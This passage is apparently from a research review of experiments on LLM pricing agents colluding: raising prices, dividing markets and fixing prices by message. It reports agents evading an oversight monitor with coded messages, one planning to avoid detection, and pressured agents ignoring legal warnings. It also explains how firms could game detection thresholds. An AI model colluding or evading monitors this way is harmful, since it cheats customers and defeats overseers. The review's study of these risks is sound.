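A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its actions. For example, the agent that planned to undercut barely did so. Fish and colleagues therefore devised a test they call implantation. They took a finished run, reset it to an early period and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. They then compared the price the agent set with its price in the original run. They made 3,024 such comparisons, using three sentences for both agents in all 42 markets and for each of periods 2 to 13.

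The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues describe this as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, although it is closer to 4 percent of the two-firm markup of 0.925. Erasing the insights could have caused part of the change. But when the researchers erased the insights and implanted four sentences about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038.

| Implanted plan | Profit prompt | Volume prompt | All runs |
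|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

Both procedures used the same price histories and erased the same file, so the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the content of the sentences. This is good evidence that GPT-4's written plans affect its prices. It is less clear how much they explain, because the test covers only the first periods of each run, when prices had not yet settled, and measures one price after each change. Almost none of the plans mention a price war.

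Fish and colleagues respond to the last point by noting that the price-war sentences had less effect on agents with the profit prompt. They infer that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them. Another, simpler explanation is that these agents tended to charge more to begin with, so a cautious plan had less room to raise their prices and an undercutting plan had more room to lower them.

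A broader analysis sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of the volume prompt was about continuing to undercut the competitor. The group most typical of the profit prompt was about keeping prices within a profitable range, and the next most typical was about reducing production costs, which the agent cannot do. One agent planned to coordinate with a production team that did not exist. Much of what the agents write is generic business advice, and only some of it bears on the price.

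Language models may be cautious about price wars because they were trained on business writing that advises against them. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while the others undercut more, fought more price wars and earned less. They leave the origin of the models' caution open because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to particular training documents. They add that published antitrust cases and papers like their own may contribute to this behaviour in later models trained on them.

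### Do the agents respond to each other's prices?

Plans to avoid a price war suggest that an agent expects retaliation. They do not show that its rival would retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the prices themselves, with the regression

$$p_{i,t} = k_i + s\,p_{i,t-1} + r\,p_{j,t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here the price of firm *i* in period *t* depends on its own previous price and on that of its rival, firm *j*. The constant *k* allows each firm in each run to have its own usual price. The coefficient *r* measures how far a firm follows its rival's price up or down, and *s* measures how sticky its own price is, and so how long any response lasts. The researchers used only periods 101 to 300, when every agent had a full 100 periods of history. Garra estimated the same equation for DeepSeek-V3.1.

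| | Response to rival (*r*) | Stickiness (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.103 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4, volume prompt | 0.022 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.077 | 0.919 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, volume prompt | 0.165 | 0.829 |

In the GPT-4 data, agents with the profit prompt set higher prices, responded more strongly and for longer to their rivals, and wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper where prices are higher.

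The estimated responses are very small, however. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and the first firm cuts its price to 1.662 for one period before returning to 1.925. If the second firm behaved exactly as the regression for the profit prompt predicts, it would initially lower its price by 0.103 × 0.263, or less than three cents, and each later reduction would be about half the one before. The first firm would gain 0.074 in profit from its cut and lose about 0.026 from all of the second firm's reductions together. With the volume prompt, it would lose about 0.004. Both losses are smaller than the gain, so neither would deter the cut.

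An agent might react far more sharply to a large price cut than the regression indicates, because the regression averages over ordinary price movements, most of which may be too small to provoke a response. Testing this requires forcing a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners. Researchers have since done so with language-model agents of the same design as those in the regression.

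Garra's estimates also weaken the argument because the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents responded more strongly to rivals under the volume prompt, which led to prices below the competitive level on average. Agents can produce a positive coefficient by copying each other's price cuts or by enforcing a cartel, so the coefficient alone is not evidence of one over the other. Garra also warns that the DeepSeek agents settled early, so the regression may mostly reflect prices that had stopped moving.

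The pattern in the written plans carried over better from GPT-4 to DeepSeek. Garra found 1,610 sentences about price wars, far more than GPT-4 had produced. Of the sentences about avoiding a price war, 73.5 percent came from the profit prompt, while 69.7 percent of those about starting one came from the volume prompt. Garra did not repeat the implantation test, so there is no evidence yet that these plans caused the difference in DeepSeek's prices.

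### Noise, unequal firms and impatience

Fish and colleagues varied the GPT-4 experiment to see whether high prices depended on its simple conditions. In one version, the attractiveness of buying nothing changed at random each period, and the prompt warned that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices were again above the Nash level with both prompts, and higher with the profit prompt. The shocks were mild, moving sales by 5 or 6 percent at the monopoly price. Every agent could also still see its rival's exact price, so the experiment did not test the problem that noise usually creates for a cartel, which is that a firm may be unable to tell whether it lost sales to a secret price cut or to weak demand.

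In another version, one firm sold a better product, with quality 2.75 instead of 2. Both firms still charged and earned more than they would have under competition, and the firm with the better product charged and earned more than the other.

The researchers also matched an agent with the profit prompt against one with the volume prompt. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the agent with the volume prompt charged less and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt adapted by charging less than it would have against another agent with that prompt, but not enough to match its opponent's earnings. This does not show which prompt a firm should choose, because that depends on what the firm would have earned with the other one. Prices can stay high even when the agents' prompts are worded differently, but Keppo and colleagues find that larger differences between the agents weaken tacit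 collusion.

The last check on the market experiment tested whether patience mattered, since impatient firms have less to fear from retaliation. At Harrington's suggestion, the researchers changed the volume prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without the change. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, and Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to write about it more.

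The lack of any effect on prices is only weak evidence against the retaliation explanation, because the instruction to prefer earlier profit did not require enough impatience for theory to predict a change. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and firms that patient can easily sustain monopoly prices.

### Bidding instead of pricing

The same approach works in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. After each auction, each agent learned whether it had won, and either the winning bid or the lowest bid that would have won. The agents gain at the seller's expense if they keep their bids low, whereas full competition would raise both bids to the item's value and leave neither agent a profit.

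The two auction prompts again differed only in emphasis. One included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, and the other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true whichever prompt the agent receives. Over 12 runs with each prompt, agents reminded about lower payments earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded about winning.

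Together, the two bidders with the first prompt therefore kept about 23 percent of the value that full competition would have given to the seller. This is well short of complete collusion, in which they would take turns winning, paying almost nothing, and each earn half the value. The auction result also depends more on the prompt than the pricing result does, because with the second prompt the bidders competed almost perfectly. Fish and colleagues collected these data in March 2024, so this result also comes from an old model.

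### When the agent receives different information

In all of these experiments, the agent sees a full record of prices and names one price per period. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on this setup. They used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper firm takes every sale, so competition should push prices down to about cost. With conventional learning algorithms it usually did, and 25 of the 28 pairings tested were in the competitive region after ten million periods.

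LLM agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even in this market. This result is stronger than the original because any agent could have doubled its sales with a tiny price cut.

Bichler and colleagues then gave each agent a summary of its own past profits instead of the full record, and had it assign a probability to each price on a list instead of choosing a single price. The program drew prices from these probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods before calling the model again. This arrangement costs less because it calls the model far less often, and a firm might well prefer it for cheap goods. Two such agents moved towards competitive prices.

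Bichler and colleagues suggest that a record of the rival's prices makes it easy for an agent to recognise and maintain a shared high price. In their account, an agent working from summaries mainly learns which of its own prices were profitable, and each failed attempt at a high price shifts it towards lower ones. This is plausible, but the two arrangements differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference matters. The result still means that an investigator who tested only a firm's model and prompt could miss what determines the price.

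### Optimising the prompt for profit

People wrote the prompts in all the experiments described so far. Firms increasingly let software improve prompts by trying one, measuring the results and having a model revise it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) asked what happens to prices when the result being measured is profit.

Tian's market has two firms and a variant of logit demand in which buyers' sensitivity to price drifts over time. Both agents run on GPT-5.2 and share one prompt. It has a fixed part, which asks for profit and wide exploration, and an open part, which at first contains only the words "no extra instruction". The optimisation then repeats three steps:

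1. Two agents with the current prompt compete in four training markets, each for 30 periods.
2. An optimiser, also an LLM, reads the full record of one agent in one market and revises the open part of the prompt. It does this for both agents in all four markets, building on its own previous revision each time.
3. The agents start again with the revised prompt.

The optimiser is instructed not to put specific prices in the prompt, because the advice should work in other markets, and not to use the prompt to pass secret messages. Tian ran three rounds of this loop.

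Even without any added advice, the agents charged prices above the competitive level, but their prices fluctuated and they divided the profit unevenly. After optimisation, prices were steadier and profits more equal. Total profit did not change significantly in any round, but the gap between each firm's profit and the profit it would earn at monopoly prices was significantly smaller after the third round than at the start (p = 0.03).

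Tian describes this as better coordination in collusion. The change is modest, since the firms' combined profit did not rise. The statistical evidence is also weak, because it comes from four short markets and only one round differed significantly from the starting point.

The optimisation loop's first revision of the prompt told the agents to compare their price with the competitor's and to watch for "cliffs", where a small increase loses many customers at once. The second advised them to "ratchet" upwards when the competitor's price rises, keeping a steady discount or premium, instead of returning to a price that worked in the past. The third told them to avoid charging the same price as a competitor or being the most expensive, and to stop experimenting sooner.

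Tian sees tacit coordination in this advice, because two firms that keep a steady distance from each other's price will move up together. The ratchet fits that reading well, but the third revision fits it less well because it recommends pricing below the other sellers, and two firms that both try this will undercut each other. None of the published advice includes punishing a price cut. The instruction to stop experimenting may have steadied prices as much as any coordination did.

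Tian then tried the final prompt in four new markets with different demand. Prices were again steady and above the competitive level, so the advice also worked outside the markets in which the optimiser had developed it. A firm could therefore optimise a prompt in simulation and use it elsewhere, which is much harder with a Q-learner.

Even in the new markets, both agents always had the same prompt. The optimiser had seen both firms' private sales and profits, and it aimed to raise their combined profit. This resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant more than two firms working independently. Tian did not test what happens when each firm optimises its own prompt using only its own records. In that case, the optimiser would have every reason to recommend undercutting whenever it was profitable.

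## Do they divide markets, and does forbidding it help?

Firms can also collude by keeping out of each other's markets, which competition lawyers call market division. If two firms both make products A and B, one can give up A and the other B, so that each has a product to itself. Researchers have looked for market division among LLM agents in Cournot games, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

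### Why dividing a market pays

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, used a market with two firms and two products. The price of each product is

$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where *Q* is the two firms' total output of that product. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50. Firm 2's costs are the other way round, so each firm has one cheap product and one expensive one. Neither can make more than 100 units in a round.

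A firm with unit cost *c* earns the most from a product by making 100 − *c* − *q*/2 units, where *q* is its rival's output of that product. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms follow this rule, and each makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round.

If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make, it becomes a monopolist and does best by selling 60 units at $70 each, for a profit of $1,800. The firms' joint profit rises by $711 a round, partly because nobody makes anything for $50 any more. Customers lose more than that, with consumer surplus falling by $889 a round.

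Each firm is tempted to break the arrangement. Making 20 units of its rival's product would raise its own profit to $2,000 and cost the rival $600. The grim trigger would deter this if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

### What GPT-4o did

Lin and colleagues ran this market for 50 rounds with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their main results come from GPT-4o. The agents kept notes for themselves, as in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. Each agent saw its own costs and up to 30 rounds of its own quantities, market shares and profits, along with the market prices. It did not know its rival's costs or how many rivals it had. In the prompt, Lin and colleagues asked for long-run profit and told the agent to think carefully about how total supply affects the price, but they did not suggest dividing the market.

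To measure specialisation, Lin and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a firm's output across products divided by the mean. With two products it reduces to

$$CV = \frac{|q_A - q_B|}{q_A + q_B}$$

which is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one. At the Nash equilibrium it is 0.27.

The agents specialised almost immediately. In all 10 runs, the measure was significantly above its Nash value. In 8 of them, the firms settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which puts the measure at 0.88. They rarely tried anything else afterwards.

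Lin and colleagues also ran a price-setting version in which firms could invest to lower their costs. In the prompt, they told agents that they did not need to sell both products and should consider switching if a rival was beating them on one. The firms still divided the market in only 2 of 10 runs. In 7 runs, one firm took over both products, and in the remaining run both firms charged the same high price.

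### Collusion or cheap production?

Later papers, including *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), describe the GPT-4o result as market division without communication. That is accurate about who made what. But a firm that is better at making one product has an innocent reason to concentrate on it, and the coefficient of variation cannot distinguish this from a cartel. The price formula can, at least in part:

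| Situation | Cheap product | Expensive product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Division with monopoly output | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| Division with full output | 100 | 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 |
| Typical GPT-4o run | 80 | 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 |

Both kinds of division have a coefficient of 1, but one raises the price above the Nash level and the other lowers it well below. The typical GPT-4o run also has a price below the Nash level. Lin and colleagues note that their agents often produced more than a monopolist would, but 80 and 5 units also add up to more than the competitive output. Customers paid less than under Nash competition and the firms earned slightly less, so these runs are not collusive by the outcome definition.

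The agents also did not need to cooperate to stay out of each other's products. When a rival makes 80 units of a product that costs you $50, your best response is to make 10, which earns only $12.50 more than making 5. Self-interest does not explain why the rival makes 80 units, since it would have earned more by making about 58.

Lin and colleagues also gave both firms the same costs for both products. Dividing the market would still have been more profitable. With every cost at $40, each firm earns $1,600 at the Nash equilibrium and $1,800 as a monopolist in one product. The agents instead split their output fairly evenly between the two products. This suggests that cost differences drove the specialisation, although firms with identical costs also have no obvious way to decide who takes which product.

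The experiment shows some signs of harm. In one run with unequal costs, a firm that had taken over product A cut its output to the monopoly level. With equal costs, total output occasionally fell close to the monopoly level even though neither firm had left a market. To show enforced collusion in such runs, a researcher would need to adapt Tran and Yu's forced price cut, pushing one firm into its rival's market to see whether the rival retaliates.

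### Later evidence on output

Two studies from 2026 give better evidence that LLM agents restrict output, but both use a single product, so they do not test market division.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 agents choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They first matched GPT-4 against a program that always played the Nash quantity, then against one that always played its best response to the previous period. GPT-4 reached the Nash decisions in all three runs against each program. But in nine runs between two GPT-4 agents, output fell to as little as half the Nash level, and average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the Nash price. Incompetence is a less likely explanation for the low output, since GPT-4 had found the Nash quantity against the programs.

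Deshpande and Jacobson also calculated that output would have returned to the Nash level within about three periods if both agents had switched to best responses. This shows only that a firm that knew the demand curve could have reached the competitive outcome. The agents did not know the curve, so the calculation does not prove the paper's claim that their restraint was deliberate.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested for retaliation. In their example, two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro started at the Nash output of 5 units each and reached the joint-profit output of 3.75 by round 5. The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625, and the other responded with 5.0. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.7, so it gave up some profit to punish the first agent. When the first agent cut its output to 2.5, the other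 returned to 3.75.

This looks like enforced collusion, but the prompt may have produced it. Yao and colleagues published the cooperative prompt they wrote for a different game, and it tells the agent to signal cooperation, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Cooperation broke down when the firms were very unequal, or when agents in larger groups saw only total output.

### A written ban and an enforced one

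If agents do divide markets, the cheapest remedy is to tell them not to. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in the market of Lin and colleagues, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, for 90 runs under each of three regimes:

- With no rule, the agents simply maximised profit.
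- With a written ban, which the paper calls a constitution, every prompt prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in some products while ceding others, and limiting output to raise prices. It also warned that regulators might be monitoring the market.
- With sanctions, a program checked the market every round and could issue a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Every prompt included a notice of each firm's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

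The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score combines the percentages by which the coefficient of variation and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceed their Nash values. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm has it all. In this market, a run counts as severe if one product makes up more than about 84 percent of either firm's output.

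| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' joint profit over the run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. It lowered the average score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages comes from 15 runs, so either change could be partly chance.

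The score ignores prices, which is also a weakness of the original measure. Two firms that each made 100 units of their cheap product and sold them for $50 would get a score of 4. If both instead cut their Nash quantities by 18 percent, the price would rise to the monopoly level of $70 and each firm's profit to $1,582, but the score would be 0 because the proportions would stay the same.

Profits do not show that the high-scoring firms exploited customers either. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 with no rule, but this figure compares profit over a whole run with Nash profit from a single round. Two competing firms would earn a Nash profit of $2,889 a round between them, so the agents' total of $79,829 equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The agents therefore earned more than competing firms would have only if their runs lasted 27 rounds or fewer. One of the published notices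 dates from round 25. Over the 50 rounds that Lin and colleagues used, the same total would be 55 percent of Nash profit.

### Why the written ban failed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to optimise respond to consequences but not to a prohibition. Their result fits this explanation, but the wording of the ban may also have contributed. Firms are forbidden to specialise and then told to choose the quantities that maximise their own profit. A firm with one product that is cheaper to make than the other cannot fully obey both instructions, since even at the Nash equilibrium it makes nearly twice as much of the cheaper one. The ban also includes no threshold for how much specialisation is too much.

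The notices in the sanctions regime were far more specific. They told firms to "diversify across commodities", reported how many compliant rounds a firm had completed and stated how many more it needed. The agents may have responded to this advice as much as to the fines, and a fairer comparison would give them the same notices with no fines attached. The written ban's failure is good evidence that a general prohibition in the prompt is unreliable, but a precise one might do better. (Other researchers have tried anti-collusion wording in price-setting games and oversight in auctions.)

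### What the sanctions assume about detection

The case for sanctions rests on a simple condition:

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* is what the sanction costs the firm. Dividing this market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. If the evidence triggers a sanction one time in four, the sanction has to cost a firm about $1,420 to deter it, roughly its competitive profit for one round. When detection takes many rounds, the extra profit accumulates and the sanction has to be larger.

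Detection in the experiment was fast and took almost no effort. The program had access to each firm's exact output of each product, and in runs with at least one sanction, the first took effect around round 5 on average. It also checked for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score the runs. The lower scores therefore show that agents will diversify when fined for not doing so, but not that customers paid less. The fall in profit doesn't show that either, because it includes the fines. Diversifying also moves production to the firm with higher costs, so customers benefit only if total output rises enough.

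A real competition authority would rarely have the information to work out how much specialisation is normal, because it would need the demand curve and each firm's costs, which firms keep private. It would also need a legal basis for fining firms that specialise without any agreement, which current law does not provide. An electricity exchange or online marketplace is a more promising setting, because the operator sees every offer and can write its own rules. Even there, firms could learn to pass the detector's checks. The two firms that cut their Nash quantities by 18 percent would look like competitors on concentration and specialisation, and they could avoid the check for simultaneous changes by moving at different times. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

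Deshpande and Jacobson propose regulating the largest firms' decisions directly. In a market of five GPT-4 firms, prices averaged 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level. When the two largest firms, which together held 60 percent of the market, had to play their best response to the previous period's output, prices fell almost to the Nash level. The other three firms also moved closer to competitive output, though the rule did not apply to them. This remedy does not require detecting collusion, but the regulator would have to know demand and costs well enough to calculate the best response, and Breyer's doubt about ordering firms to ignore their rivals' reactions would still apply.

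## What happens when the agents can talk and negotiate?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent could only observe its rivals' prices or output. But a firm could easily give its pricing agent an email account, which would make explicit collusion possible. In theory, talking can help firms coordinate on a price, though it need not, since a promise to charge the monopoly price does not remove the gain from undercutting. Patient firms can sustain many different prices, and they may struggle to settle on one if they can only watch each other. If they can talk, they can propose a price and explain a price change before a rival mistakes it for an attack.

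### The first comparisons

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, compared firms with and without messages before Fish and colleagues had run their main experiment. They had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products that each cost 2 to make. Firm 1's sales in each round are

$$q_1 = 1400 - 200p_1 + 100p_2$$

and firm 2's formula is the mirror image. A firm that raises its price by 1 therefore loses 200 sales, half of them to its rival. The Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8.

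Each agent saw details of the last 20 rounds and averages for up to 400 rounds, and revised a written strategy every 20 rounds. The prompt encouraged agents to explore prices and set their goal as maximising their own profit, not beating the other player. In the version with messages, the two agents could talk about any topic up to three times before setting each price. The sample message in the prompt was about how awesome smart agents are and gave no hint about prices.

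Without messages, prices settled at around 7. With messages, the agents were discussing prices within 20 rounds and often announced a change before making it. Their prices rose slowly and were very close to 8 after 1,000 rounds. The demand formula gives the value of each step:

| Price both firms charge | Profit per firm | Gain from the best one-round undercut | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
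| 6 (Nash) | 3,200 | 0 | 6,400 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 112.5 | 4,900 |
| 8 (monopoly) | 3,600 | 450 | 3,600 |

The agents reached a price of 7 without communicating, which already gave them three-quarters of the profit that collusion could bring. Raising the price to 8 adds only 100 to each firm's profit per round, while customers lose another 1,300. It also quadruples what a firm gains by undercutting. Under a grim trigger, firms need a discount factor of at least 0.27 to sustain a price of 7 and at least 0.53 to sustain 8. The agents that talked therefore ended at a price that is harder to sustain. The researchers did not force a price cut to test whether the agents would defend it.

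To test whether the messages caused the price rise, Han and colleagues restarted the run from round 400 without messages. Prices leveled off immediately. This is a sensible test, but they ran it only once, for 200 rounds, and their appendix lists only one full run with messages.

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with five runs per setting. The team included all three researchers from the earlier paper and used the same GPT-4 version and price benchmarks. Prices again settled at about 7 without messages and near 8 with them. When the team cut off the messages after round 400, prices ended between 7 and 8, but this may be the same run as the earlier replay, since the descriptions match so closely. The pricing game cost about $3,000, which helps to explain the small number of runs, and the team calls its findings a proof of concept.

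At first the agents avoided discussing prices or mentioned only broad ranges, and later they agreed on specific prices. Wu and colleagues had kept phrases such as "price war" out of the prompts, and they conclude that the agents discovered the benefit of cooperating during the game instead of recalling it from their training. The evidence doesn't settle this, because a model that had learned about cartels in training but was cautious about proposing one to an unfamiliar agent could produce the same pattern.

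### Five sellers with a private channel

A formula stood in for the buyers in those games. In the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, the buyers are also LLM agents, so they can refuse a price and hold out for a better one.

Stock exchanges use the same format. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and each agent can trade one lot of metal per round. After each round, a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the average of its two prices. For example, a buyer who bids $94 and a seller who asks $92 trade at $93. Opening offers can influence a whole session, so the researchers started each one with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100.

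Each seller can send one message per round to the other four, who read it at the start of the next round. Buyers cannot message each other. The prompt doesn't suggest what to say, although the researchers expected capable models to treat the channel itself as a hint to collude. One seller's first message was "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". The team ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without, all with GPT-4.1.

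To measure coordination, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's reflections, plans and notes and give a score from 1 to 4. They withheld the sellers' messages to see how much intent was visible in the reasoning alone. The scores were very consistent, with an agreement of 0.948, where 1 is perfect, when the model scored 500 rounds ten times each. But consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and the team did not compare them with human ones. Withholding the messages also doesn't fully isolate the reasoning, because sellers describe their conversations in their notes. The notes of sellers who have a channel can therefore contain more signs of coordination for the model to score.

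| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) | 28 |

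The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column is a rough estimate of lots sold, calculated by dividing the sellers' profit by the average margin over their $80 valuation. They could have sold at most 150 lots.

Sellers who could exchange messages scored higher for coordination, and their asks stayed above $90 and grew more alike. Asks from sellers who couldn't were not above $90 after the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. The trade prices support this less clearly than the asks do, because the average trade price with messages was $90.52, barely above the $90 benchmark, and its confidence interval overlaps with the one for sellers without messages.

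The sellers who talked also seem to have earned less, because they held out for high prices that many buyers refused to pay. By estimate, nearly half the sales disappeared. At these volumes, buyers' total gain from trade also falls, from about $980 to about $410. Customers were therefore worse off, as the definition of collusion requires, but the sellers don't seem to have benefited as members of a profitable cartel would.

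The $90 benchmark is also only one of many prices at which supply equals demand. It is the midpoint between what the metal is worth to sellers ($80) and to buyers ($100), and at any price in between, all five sellers would want to sell and all five buyers would want to buy. With one buyer for every seller, a seller also doesn't have to win a customer from anyone else. An ask above $90 may therefore be hard bargaining with the buyers, not restraint towards the other sellers, so the best evidence of collusion in this experiment is what the sellers wrote to each other about not undercutting.

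### Mixed models, oversight and pressure

Agrawal and colleagues also varied the sellers' models, with a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet buyers. When all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, the average trade price was $91.44 and the sellers' profit was $603. When all ran on Claude, the average price was $88.63 and the profit was $536. With three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers, the average price was $89.37 and the profit was $638. That was the highest profit of the three groups, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish which group earns the most. The Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to secure a trade.

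Changing the buyers affected profit almost as much as removing the message channel did. GPT-4.1 sellers with the channel earned $451 from GPT-4.1 buyers and $603 from the mixture of buyers. This is a reason for caution about any result from a single kind of buyer.

In the oversight sessions, the prompt included a warning that sellers would lose their trading licences if the exchange found them colluding. Another agent read their messages each round and scored them from 1 to 4. The first score of 4 permanently limited every seller's messages to five characters and added a second warning to the prompt.

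The sellers usually began by discussing prices openly and soon triggered the limit. Some then gave up, but others kept trying with messages such as "wait" or a single downward arrow, which might mean "lower your ask". One seller planned from the start to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". This looks like a plan to avoid detection, but a seller who only wanted to stay within the rules might write the same sentence.

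Oversight lowered the average trade price to $86.24, which was clearly below the price with unmonitored messages but not clearly below the price with no messages. Much of the effect may therefore have come from removing the message channel, which a market operator could do without an overseer. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the warning, because the researchers never limited messages without also giving the warning.

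In the pressure sessions, the researchers added a message from the company's chief executive. It told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their closed trades and would decommission them if they did not maintain "healthy profit margins". The average trade price rose to about $96. Sellers had high coordination scores from the first round, and adding oversight did not visibly change the price. Agrawal and colleagues infer that the agents prioritized satisfying the chief executive over avoiding punishment.

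A simpler explanation is that the message rewards a high average price, not a high profit. A seller could obey it without talking to anyone, by refusing every low-priced trade. By the tenth round of one session, a seller was asking $96.77 and noted that there had been no trades, yet it still urged the others to stay united. The researchers acknowledge that pressured sellers may keep their prices high without colluding, and they did not test the pressure on sellers who couldn't message each other. Even so, the result should worry a firm that relies on a legal warning in its prompt, because an ordinary demand for better margins cancelled the warning's effect on price.

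### A wider but looser auction test

Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 13 models instead of two. Three buyers and three sellers, all LLM agents, trade over eight rounds. They can't see each other's current offers, but any agent can message any other, including in private. OpenAI's o3 model then gives each agent an "illegality score" out of 10 based on the logs.

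The share of games in which a model scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. It was 36 percent for Claude Opus 4, 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51 percent for o3, which scored all the models' conduct, including its own.

The published messages leave little doubt that some agents were trying to fix prices. A Grok 4 agent told the three sellers to ask 67, 68 and 68. A GPT-4o agent proposed that it and another seller take turns winning. Other agents exploited the rule that a matched bid and ask trade at their midpoint. In one game, a DeepSeek R1 seller offered to ask 14 if a buyer would bid 50, so that they would trade at 32. These extreme offers let the pair trade ahead of rivals whose posted prices were closer to 32.

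This test is much less informative than the one by Agrawal and colleagues. Mazur does not report how many games each model played, so readers can't tell whether a ten-point difference between two models is more than chance. The test has no competitive price for comparison, so it can't measure how much the schemes cost anyone. The post gives four high-scoring examples from games in which agents on the same side could not write to each other, but it does not report what share of those games scored that high. The o3 model also gave high scores for deals between one buyer and one seller, but a buyer and seller who agree to trade at 70 may simply be bargaining.

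The prompt may also have made the agents less careful. It described each one as solely an "execution algorithm" and stated that another system handled risk checks, which gave the agents some reason to think they weren't responsible for legal compliance. The test shows that agents built on models from several developers will propose price-fixing when they can communicate, but its percentages don't reliably rank the models.

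### Vending machines on the same street

Both auctions are short games in which messaging is prominent and the agents have little else to do. In simulations of a year in business, an agent has many other ways to make money and has to decide for itself whether a deal with its rivals is worth pursuing.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench 2, the best-known test of this kind. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The score is the final bank balance, which Andon Labs averages over five runs, according to Epoch AI. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

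In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. A price agreement made by email leaves a written record of who proposed what, so researchers don't have to infer intentions from prices.

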